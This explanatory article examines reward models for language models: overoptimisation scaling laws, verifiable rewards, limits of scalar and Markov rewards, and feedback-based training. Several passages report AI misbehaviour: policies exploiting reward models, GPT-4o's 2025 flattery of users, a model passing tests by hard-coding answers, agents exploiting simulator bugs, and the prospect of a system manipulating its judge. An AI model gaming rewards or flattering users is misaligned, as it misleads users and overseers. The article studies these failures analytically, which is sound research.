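Testing the second reason requires knowing how good a policy's answers really are, and asking people to rate enough of them is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those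 labels, using 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a policy against one of the small models and recorded the scores from both that model and the gold model.

They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Both methods led to overoptimisation, in which the small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

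Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score R, measured from zero for the original policy, closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both constants vary with the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of training data.

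For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, with a gold score of 1.25 standard deviations. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score if α = 1 and β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
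| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and generating over 40 times as many answers as the peak requires makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a d of about 4.5, where the gold score is about 1.8.

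The paper gives the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", which is correct. The best of 100 was about a tornado, which the small model scored 0.90 and the gold model −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge, so even the experiment's "true" score was a fallible judgement.

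Random errors in the reward model would not explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score is the true quality plus random noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise varies as much as the quality. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average, so the noise halves the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. This supports Karpathy's second reason. Errors on unfamiliar answers can make further training harmful, rather than just slowing learning as random errors do.

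Gao and colleagues found that, among language models of 2022, a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. They warned, however, that their curves might no longer hold for a system able to deliberately manipulate its judge.

Training without a separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods like DPO, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

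More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can improve on the original by more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. If p = 1 and K is large, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. Letting K grow faster than log(pM) brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

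The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, but a real reward model can generalise. Aouad and colleagues therefore ran an experiment like Gao's, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M for 99.0%, and M for 57.1%. The first two fits are too close to separate, but under either one, each further gain requires many times more data. The researchers have not yet tested this with human raters or by training a policy. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy.

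### Three ways to delay the decline

The KL penalty is the usual defence. When Gao and colleagues varied it, a stronger penalty made the policy stop closer to the original but did not change its gold score at a given distance, so the penalty had the same effect as ending training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings, and they tested only one combination of policy and reward model sizes.

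Another defence is an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. Suppose three models score the tornado answer 0.9, −0.2 and 0.1. If the policy receives the lowest score, it gains nothing from the first model's mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of ensembles, and the title of one includes the claim that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can only help with errors that its members don't share. If the raters preferred long answers, every member would learn to reward length.

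Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance d among k successive reward models would add

β d log k

to the gold score. In the reinforcement learning example above, using four reward models instead of one would add about 2.5 points to the peak of 1.8. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the formula must fail if the rounds become too short. Still, it is consistent with the experience of Christiano and colleagues, whose policies stopped exploiting the reward model when fresh feedback kept arriving.

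### When people prefer the wrong answer

All three defences bring the reward model's scores closer to the raters' choices, or limit the harm when they differ. They don't help if the raters choose badly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this problem, since the gold model was right by definition.

Flattery is the best-known example. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

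OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, the usual tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the model. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results. It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the ratings' contribution is uncertain.

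Nobody would choose "The the the the the the" over a real answer, so new comparisons would correct that error. But users in the trial liked the flattering model. A reward model that predicted their reactions perfectly would have given it a high score, and more ratings from the same users would have reinforced the mistake. Combining several reward signals didn't prevent the problem, because OpenAI had balanced them wrongly. The company responded by adding tests for flattery and agreeing to block the release of a model that flatters users, even if they like it.

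### Whether judges limit what a system can learn

People can reward bad answers, as flattery shows, but they may also fail to reward very good ones. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system trained on human judgement cannot discover strategies that its raters underestimate. They say that this reliance on raters usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

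They object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from those consequences. An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it is prejudging. A person can still provide a grounded reward, for example by eating the cake and saying whether it tastes good. Other grounded rewards include a language student's exam results, a patient's resting heart rate and the measured strength of a new material.

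Karpathy replies to the ceiling argument in the same post where he criticises RLHF. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several, a difference he calls the generator-discriminator gap. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot learned a backflip from people who only had to recognise one. The limit is therefore what raters can recognise, rather than what they can do themselves.

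A group of raters can also be more reliable than any of its members. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two answers, independently of the others, the majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. A reward model trained on many such choices could judge answers more accurately than the people it learned from.

Adding more raters doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake. Asking more backgammon experts to rate positions, for example, might only have reinforced the belief in slotting, which top players gave up after TD-Gammon learned a better move from the results of games. Silver and Sutton's ceiling therefore applies when experts share a mistaken belief and don't see the consequences, but it doesn't describe a backflip well, because the raters can see the robot land.

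Grounded rewards have difficulties too. Silver and Sutton list likes, profit and sales as possible signals, and a like is very similar to the thumbs-up that may have encouraged GPT-4o to flatter people. It is a real reaction, but users usually give it before they find out whether the advice works. Better evidence can take a long time. A Go program can finish millions of games in a few days, while it may take months to find out whether a health assistant's advice improved someone's fitness.

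Silver and Sutton suggest letting people choose the goal through a neural network that combines signals according to what the user asks for. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then adjust the network. But this brings back a learned reward that a policy could exploit, and it makes human approval the final test. Silver and Sutton expect people could correct a bad reward gradually as they noticed problems, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee success.

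### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since founded a company to pursue learning from experience. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised the company. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the financing, Europe's largest seed round so far. Nvidia and Google also invested, and the British Business Bank and the UK's Sovereign AI fund supported the round (UKTN, 2026).

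The company says it wants to "make first contact with superintelligence" by building what it calls a superlearner, a system that would work everything out for itself instead of learning from people. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia, Huang and Lin say the system will have no pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast collection of human text. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, Kahn (September 2026) reported that three of the new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, also led the research on spinning tops.

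The investment shows that experienced investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the idea works. Stanciuc (2026) noted in June, in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, that the company had no product. Learning without any human data also goes further than Silver and Sutton do in their essay, where they expect experience to outweigh human data but not replace it entirely. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but an AlphaStar agent trained without them was far weaker than one that only imitated people. A system that learns everything for itself would face a much larger version of the exploration problem that AlphaStar's developers used human games to solve.

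### What checkable answers have shown

Karpathy wrote in August 2024 that nobody had yet convincingly applied what he considered real reinforcement learning to a language model at scale in an open domain. The difficulty was finding a reward. He asked how anyone could objectively score a joke, a summary or an answer to a slightly ambiguous programming question. This problem doesn't arise in mathematics when a program can check the answer.

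Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed in January 2025 that a similar reward could improve a general language model. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, started from a model trained on ordinary text and earned rewards for correct final answers to mathematics problems, for code that passed tests, and for using the required format. DeepSeek reported that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model here because it had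 found that such models could be gamed during long training, which was Karpathy's second objection. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also used reward models for general requests, where no program can check whether an answer is helpful.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a language model that had scored 35 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Models have become much stronger at mathematics since then. Leading laboratories do not publish their full training recipes, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement came from verifiable rewards. The two Olympiad models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which a formal proof checker can't check, so their training may have relied partly on learned judges. DeepSeek's result is better evidence for the effect of verifiable rewards, because the company described its method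 and reported scores from before and after training with them.

R1-Zero also helps to separate two explanations for AlphaGo Zero's success, that its reward came from real outcomes and that its opponent kept improving, because R1-Zero had no opponent. Like RLHF, its training used a single reward and a fixed target, but the reward came from checking answers instead of from a learned judge. Its large gain suggests that rewarding real outcomes may matter more than adversarial play, at least for problems with definite answers. But R1-Zero started with a great deal of knowledge from human text, while AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, so the comparison doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero could have done without an opponent. In a game such as poker, the skill to be learned is how to cope with an opponent.

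A fixed set of problems has the same drawback as a fixed opponent, because a model learns little from problems it almost always or almost never solves. Self-play automatically supplies a suitably difficult opponent, but someone has to keep finding harder checkable problems unless a model can invent them.

### Checks can be gamed too

A check usually covers less than its designer wants. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a model can pass them by writing a program that stores the three correct answers and sorts nothing. A model can also receive the full reward on a mathematics problem by reaching the right number through faulty reasoning. Formal proof checkers are much harder to fool, but a valid proof is of little use if someone has formalised the original question incorrectly.

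Agents have also exploited flaws in the rules of games. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents won by riding boxes, which the simulator allowed by mistake, and the first adversary to beat KataGo exploited the scoring rules. Both won under the rules as implemented, but not quite in the way the designers intended. Replacing a learned judge with a programmed check removes the errors that come from imitating people, but any errors in the check remain, and a policy strongly optimised for reward may find those too.

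Karpathy later became sceptical even of reinforcement learning that doesn't use a learned judge. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he called its reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game. He still considered reinforcement learning better than imitating human answers, and expected developers to use much more of it. He also saw promise in training models in interactive environments, where they can act and see the results. But he thought people learn intellectual skills in more efficient ways that nobody has yet reproduced in a machine. That doubt would remain even if a check were impossible to game, because even an accurate grade contains no explanation of how to find a better answer.

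## What one number can express, and how much it can teach

Karpathy's doubt is about how much a learner can get from a reward, which is a separate question from whether one number can express the goal. AlphaGo Zero's reward of +1 or −1 expressed the goal of Go exactly, but it gave so little guidance about individual moves that the program relied on search to provide it.

### The reward hypothesis

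Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that a system receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines this claim. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. An agent may need abilities that are not specified in its reward. OpenAI's hiders, for example, learned to build shelters although they were rewarded mainly for staying out of sight.

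*Reward is enough* describes the reward as a single number that can represent goals such as a weighted combination of objectives. It treats methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) contest this view and argue against relying on scalar rewards.

An example shows what a weighted combination can miss. Suppose three chatbots are scored from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and harmlessness, and each chatbot gets the same two scores on every answer it gives. Eager helps with every request, including dangerous ones, and Refuser helps with none. Moderate gives partial answers that are somewhat helpful and somewhat safe.

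| Chatbot | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average of the two | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refuser | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, Eager's total is w, Refuser's is 1 − w and Moderate's is 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so Moderate never has the highest total, although it is the only chatbot that doesn't score zero on either measure. Tossing a coin to choose between Eager and Refuser gives an average of 0.5 on both measures, higher than Moderate's 0.45, even though each answer is still either harmful or useless.

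The problem comes from adding the two scores, and a single number still works if they are combined differently. If the reward for each answer is the lower of its two scores, Moderate earns 0.45 and the other two earn nothing. The developer has to take the lower score before averaging over answers. Otherwise the coin toss, which averages 0.5 on both measures, would again score higher than Moderate.

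Some goals can't be expressed by any fixed reward for individual answers, because they set a limit on an average. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful chatbot that gives harmful answers at most 10% of the time. Bold answers have a helpfulness of 1 but are harmful 20% of the time, while cautious answers have a helpfulness of 0.4 and are never harmful. Bold answers alone break the limit, so the developer prefers cautious ones. Now suppose the chatbot refuses half of all requests, and refusals have a helpfulness of 0 and are never harmful. If it gives bold answers to the other half, its average helpfulness is 0.5 and it causes harm 10% of the time, which is within the limit. With cautious answers, its average helpfulness is only 0.2, so the developer now prefers bold ones.

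No fixed reward can produce this reversal. The refusals add the same amount to both averages and halve the difference between bold and cautious answers, so whichever scored higher still does. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and cite an earlier proof that a single reward generally can't replace such a limit.

A penalty for harm doesn't solve the problem either. The best policy within the limit gives bold and cautious answers equally often, for an average helpfulness of 0.7. If the penalty is less than 3 points per harmful answer, the chatbot scores highest by always being bold, and if it is more than 3, by always being cautious. At exactly 3 points, every mixture of bold and cautious answers scores the same. A developer could keep adjusting the penalty during training as the rate of harm changes, but then the reward is no longer a fixed description of the goal.

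### Rewards without memory

Another restriction is that most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the present situation and action, and sometimes on the next situation, but not on anything earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some tasks have no Markov reward that makes the acceptable policies, and only those, the best. One example is walking across a grid in any direction, as long as the direction never changes.

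In a simple example, an agent visits two rooms in turn, each with a left and a right button, and must press a different button in each room. Pressing left in room 1 and right in room 2 is acceptable, and so is the reverse. For left–right to get more reward than left–left, the right button must give more reward than the left in room 2. But for right–left to get more reward than right–right, the left button must give more reward than the right in room 2, which contradicts the first requirement.

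A single-number reward could express this task if it could depend on which button the agent pressed in the previous room, so the obstacle is a lack of memory. Bowling and colleagues note that later work solved this example by adding information to the description of the situation.

Such tasks are not rare in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward, and that share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, though it needs a complete description of the environment.

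An agent can also need memory to avoid risk. Suppose it first receives 0 or 1 points at random and then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more. If it dislikes variation in the total enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it must remember the first result. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines risk along with multiple objectives and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

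### When the hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
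- Independence: if A is better than B, a gamble that might give A is better than the same gamble with B in its place.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a number from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

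The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They are enough to give every history a value, u, and the reward for each step can then be the change in u. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. With the fifth axiom, the value of a history that starts with step t and continues with h becomes

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

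where r(t) is a reward that needs no memory and γ(t) is the multiplier for that step. The two-room task breaks this axiom, because the best button in room 2 depends on what the agent did in room 1.

The other exceptions violate different axioms. A limit on average harm violates independence, and majority preferences that form a cycle violate transitivity. A developer who would accept no chance of a catastrophic answer for any amount of helpfulness violates continuity, because with finite rewards some chance is always small enough to accept. Someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be compared violates completeness.

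The theorem settles which goals one number can express, but people can still disagree about the exceptions. Bowling and colleagues conclude that some constrained goals fall outside their definition of a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead argues from the same analysis that accepting the hypothesis means ruling out goals whose values can't be compared or measured on one scale, so researchers should be open to other ways of describing goals. This matters in practice to a developer whose actual goal contains a strict limit or an absolute priority, because a weighted sum will trade it away.

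Even a reward that expresses a goal perfectly may be useless for finding a solution. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that when the goal is to follow one particular policy, a reward can always express it by giving +1 for every action the policy would choose and −1 for any other. But a developer who can calculate this reward already has the policy.

### How many bits there are in a result

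A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning the result provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1, and it falls quickly when success is rare, because a failure that everyone expected tells the learner almost nothing.

The last column of the table applies this to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models on verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its reward is 7/8 above the average and the others are 1/8 below. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

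| Chance of success | Bits per result | Chance that eight attempts all have the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the chance of success, p, is small, the number of attempts needed to estimate the gradient reliably grows in proportion to 1/p. A problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts therefore needs about ten times as many attempts as one it solves once in a hundred. In symmetric games, self-play keeps the chance of winning near one half, where each result carries the most information.

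A single result also can't show which step of a solution was responsible for it, just as a lost game of Go doesn't show which move was bad. If a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 12, GRPO penalizes all 20 steps equally. If every step were equally likely to be the wrong one, identifying it would take log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A win-or-lose result provides at most one bit, so at least five results would be needed.

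The one-bit limit applies to a pass-or-fail result or a single human comparison, but a reward model's score can take many values and draws on thousands of comparisons. The score still leaves out some of the information the network has computed. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, used the list of numbers from which a reward model calculates its score. They compared the lists for different answers to the same prompt and moved the scores of answers with similar lists closer together. With GRPO, this raised win rates by up to 6.3 points on one benchmark and 8.3 on another, both judged by AI models. Randomly reassigning the lists to other answers gave worse results than using the ordinary scores, so the lists contained useful information about the answers.

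### Learning from an error message

Many checks produce more than a pass or a fail. When a program crashes, for instance, the error message may say that line 73 divided by zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages to train the model on its own failed attempts:

1. The model attempts a problem, and the program that checks the attempt returns its feedback.
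2. The same model receives the problem again, now with the feedback and, if another attempt succeeded, that solution. It doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of the original attempt.
3. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without feedback, towards the ones it calculated with feedback.

Each possible token has its own training signal,

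log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback).

In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the numbers up to n, and the feedback was that it should not include n. The model had written a range ending at n + 1. If the feedback reduced the probability of the "+ 1" from 80% to 10%, the signal there would be log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, while it would stay near zero for the correct parts of the program.

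The researchers tested this on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest questions. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 27.9% to 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched that version's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. The tests used in training were a random half of those used for the final score. Both methods had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but the scores measure how well the model learned these problems rather than how well it would do on new ones.

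To find out why the method worked, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the signals across all the tokens in an attempt into one number. The model still beat GRPO, but by less than with a separate signal for each token. Part of the gain therefore came from the information in the feedback and part from assigning credit to particular tokens.

The method can also help when the only feedback is a pass or a fail, by using a successful attempt as feedback for failed ones. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Most of that gain came from one model's results in chemistry, and GRPO was ahead in three of the ten comparisons after five hours of training.

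Error messages matter most when a model has not yet solved a problem, because a pass-or-fail reward provides no signal until the first success. Hübotter and colleagues tested nine problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, training on the feedback found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated independent attempts and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation without training the model. The sample is small and includes only problems that at least one of the methods solved, but the result is consistent with the argument about bits.

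### Learning from a critique

A reader can explain what is wrong with an essay, even though an essay doesn't produce an error message. Song and colleagues had a 235-billion-parameter language model critique answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, which then tried again. Simply rewarding both attempts mostly taught the smaller model to use critiques, which users don't normally provide. The researchers wanted to improve its first answer and tried two ways to do so.

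In self-distillation, the model learns to give the revised answer on its first attempt, without seeing the critique. Training compares the revised answer's reward with the average for first attempts. If it compared revised answers only with one another, the model would have nothing to learn once the critiques made nearly all of them correct. In feedback modelling, the model learns both to earn rewards and to predict the critique. A critique of a failed attempt contains many words to predict, so the model can learn from it even when no attempt succeeds.

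The table shows results for first answers without a critique. Stories have scores from 1 to 10, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Original model | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with a critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
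| MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Short stories | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were large on the puzzles but only two to four points on MATH-500. The puzzles' test problems closely resembled their training problems, so a correction to one was likely to help with the next. An AI model judged the stories, so those scores have the weaknesses of any learned judge.

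The critic had about 29 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the improvement may come from the critic's greater knowledge. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse. The content of the critiques therefore mattered, but the experiment doesn't show how much a critic no stronger than the learner would have helped.

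### Scores for steps and rubrics

Another way to provide more information is to reward each step. A process reward model scores the steps of a solution separately, so a mistake at step 12 doesn't have to count against step 3. But paying people to label the steps is expensive, and automatic labels contain errors that harm training.

A program can measure some of a search agent's progress. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes agents that receive up to 1 point for their answer and up to 0.25 more for finding relevant material. If every attempt in a group gives an equally wrong answer, the bonus still distinguishes useful searches from useless ones. A completely correct answer always outscores a completely wrong one, but the bonus can change the ranking when answer scores differ by less than 0.25. For example, an answer worth 0.5 after a perfect search outscores an answer worth 0.7 after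 a useless search.

A rubric divides the judgement of an answer into separate criteria. For medical advice, these might include asking about other medicines, giving the correct dose and saying when to see a doctor. Ten yes-or-no criteria have 1,024 possible patterns of marks, which can carry up to 10 bits of information. Adding up the marks leaves only 11 possible totals, which can carry at most about 3.5 bits. A sum, weighted or not, also lets good marks elsewhere make up for a dangerous dose. A developer could avoid this by giving no reward when an answer fails an essential criterion, or could keep the separate marks as feedback for the model to read. Both options still need a judge for each criterion, and if the judge is a language model, its mistakes become part of the reward.

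In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare scores with written comments on individual steps. They trained one model to solve problems and another, the verifier, to comment on each step and find the first mistake. The solver then restarted from every step up to that point and could see the comments. Only correct final answers earned a reward. The table shows how different versions performed on MATH-500.

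| How the solver trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on final answers only | 74.6% |
| Restarting at the mistake, without comments | 74.8% |
| Restarting at the mistake, with comments | 78.5% |
| Restarting at every step up to the mistake, without comments | 79.1% |
| Restarting at every step up to the mistake, with comments | 84.6% |
| The same, with scores for steps added to the reward | 82.6% |

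Restarting from several places accounted for nearly half of the improvement over GRPO, and the comments accounted for the rest. An earlier system, which turned its verifier's comments into numerical scores for steps, reached 81.4%. The 3.2-point difference is only 16 problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the new method averaged 51.1% and the earlier system 46.1%, but some of them are very small.

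### When the feedback is wrong

A critique is an opinion and may be mistaken, unlike an error message, which reports what a program did. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge their verifier, and by its assessment the verifier located errors correctly 8% of the time at the start of training and 68% by the end. Rewarding only final answers limits the damage from wrong critiques, because if one causes every new attempt to fail, all the rewards are equal and the solver doesn't change. Even with a verifier that hadn't had this training, accuracy was 75.2%, slightly above GRPO's. This safeguard requires an answer that a program can check, so it isn't available for stories, and it doesn't catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

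Hübotter and colleagues' method has no such safeguard, because the feedback changes the model's probabilities directly. They acknowledge that a model may be unable to learn from uninformative or misleading feedback. The model must also be able to understand the feedback, and one with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with this method than with GRPO. Combining the two methods helped another small model considerably but slightly reduced a larger one's accuracy.

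The method also became unstable when the copy of the model that received the feedback changed as quickly as the model it was teaching. Accuracy peaked at 36.1% before training broke down, compared with about 50% when the researchers made that copy change more slowly. The method adds little computation because recalculating probabilities is much faster than writing a new answer. Song and colleagues' approach requires more computation because a large model has to write the critiques and the learner has to write a second answer.

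## Models that invent their own problems

Better feedback lets a model learn more from each problem, but the model still needs problems of suitable difficulty. In proposer-solver self-play, a proposer writes these problems for a solver. The two are often the same network given different instructions.

### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that took turns controlling one agent. Alice set a task by doing it, for example by turning on a light in a maze and opening a door. Bob then had to put everything back or, in another version, repeat the task after the simulator had reset the maze. The rewards were

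γ · max(0, t_B − t_A) for Alice, and

−γ · t_B for Bob,

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob took, and γ is a constant. If Bob failed, t_B was the number of steps that Alice had left before the time limit.

Suppose the limit is 80 steps, γ is 1 and Alice takes 10 steps. If Bob also needs 10, Alice earns nothing. If he needs 25, she earns 15. If he fails, his time is counted as the 70 steps Alice left unused, so she earns 70 − 10 = 60. If Alice had taken 30 steps and Bob had failed, she would have earned only 50 − 30 = 20. The best tasks for Alice are therefore the shortest ones that Bob can't yet do. Once Bob has learned them, Alice has to find harder ones.

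In a simple world with no randomness, when Alice's and Bob's policies are in equilibrium, Bob takes the shortest route between any two situations. If Bob took a longer route somewhere, Alice could earn a reward by setting that task and taking the shortest route. Bob would then gain by learning the shorter route, so the two policies could not have been in equilibrium.

In the maze, Alice at first touched nothing, then set tasks involving one object, and later two and three. A version of Alice that moved at random never used more than one object. Practice with Alice helped Bob learn to reach a flag in fewer attempts, although this count excludes the practice itself. The benefit depended on how closely the practice resembled the real task, in which Bob had to turn on a light. When Bob's job was to undo Alice's actions, practice helped much more if the light was usually on at the start than if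 it was usually off, because Bob learned to turn it back on.

### Paying for problems of medium difficulty

Alice shows that a task is possible by doing it. A language model can write a problem that has no answer, so its reward has to discourage impossible problems as well as easy ones. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let the solver attempt each problem several times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

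0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and 1 − p otherwise.

For solve rates of 0, 0.25 and 1, the rewards are 0, 0.75 and 0.

The formula seems to favour problems that the solver almost never solves, but those usually fail on every attempt and earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the solver makes eight attempts at each problem, the average reward for proposing a problem peaks at 0.65, when each attempt has about a 26% chance of success. When that chance is 1%, the reward averages only 0.07.

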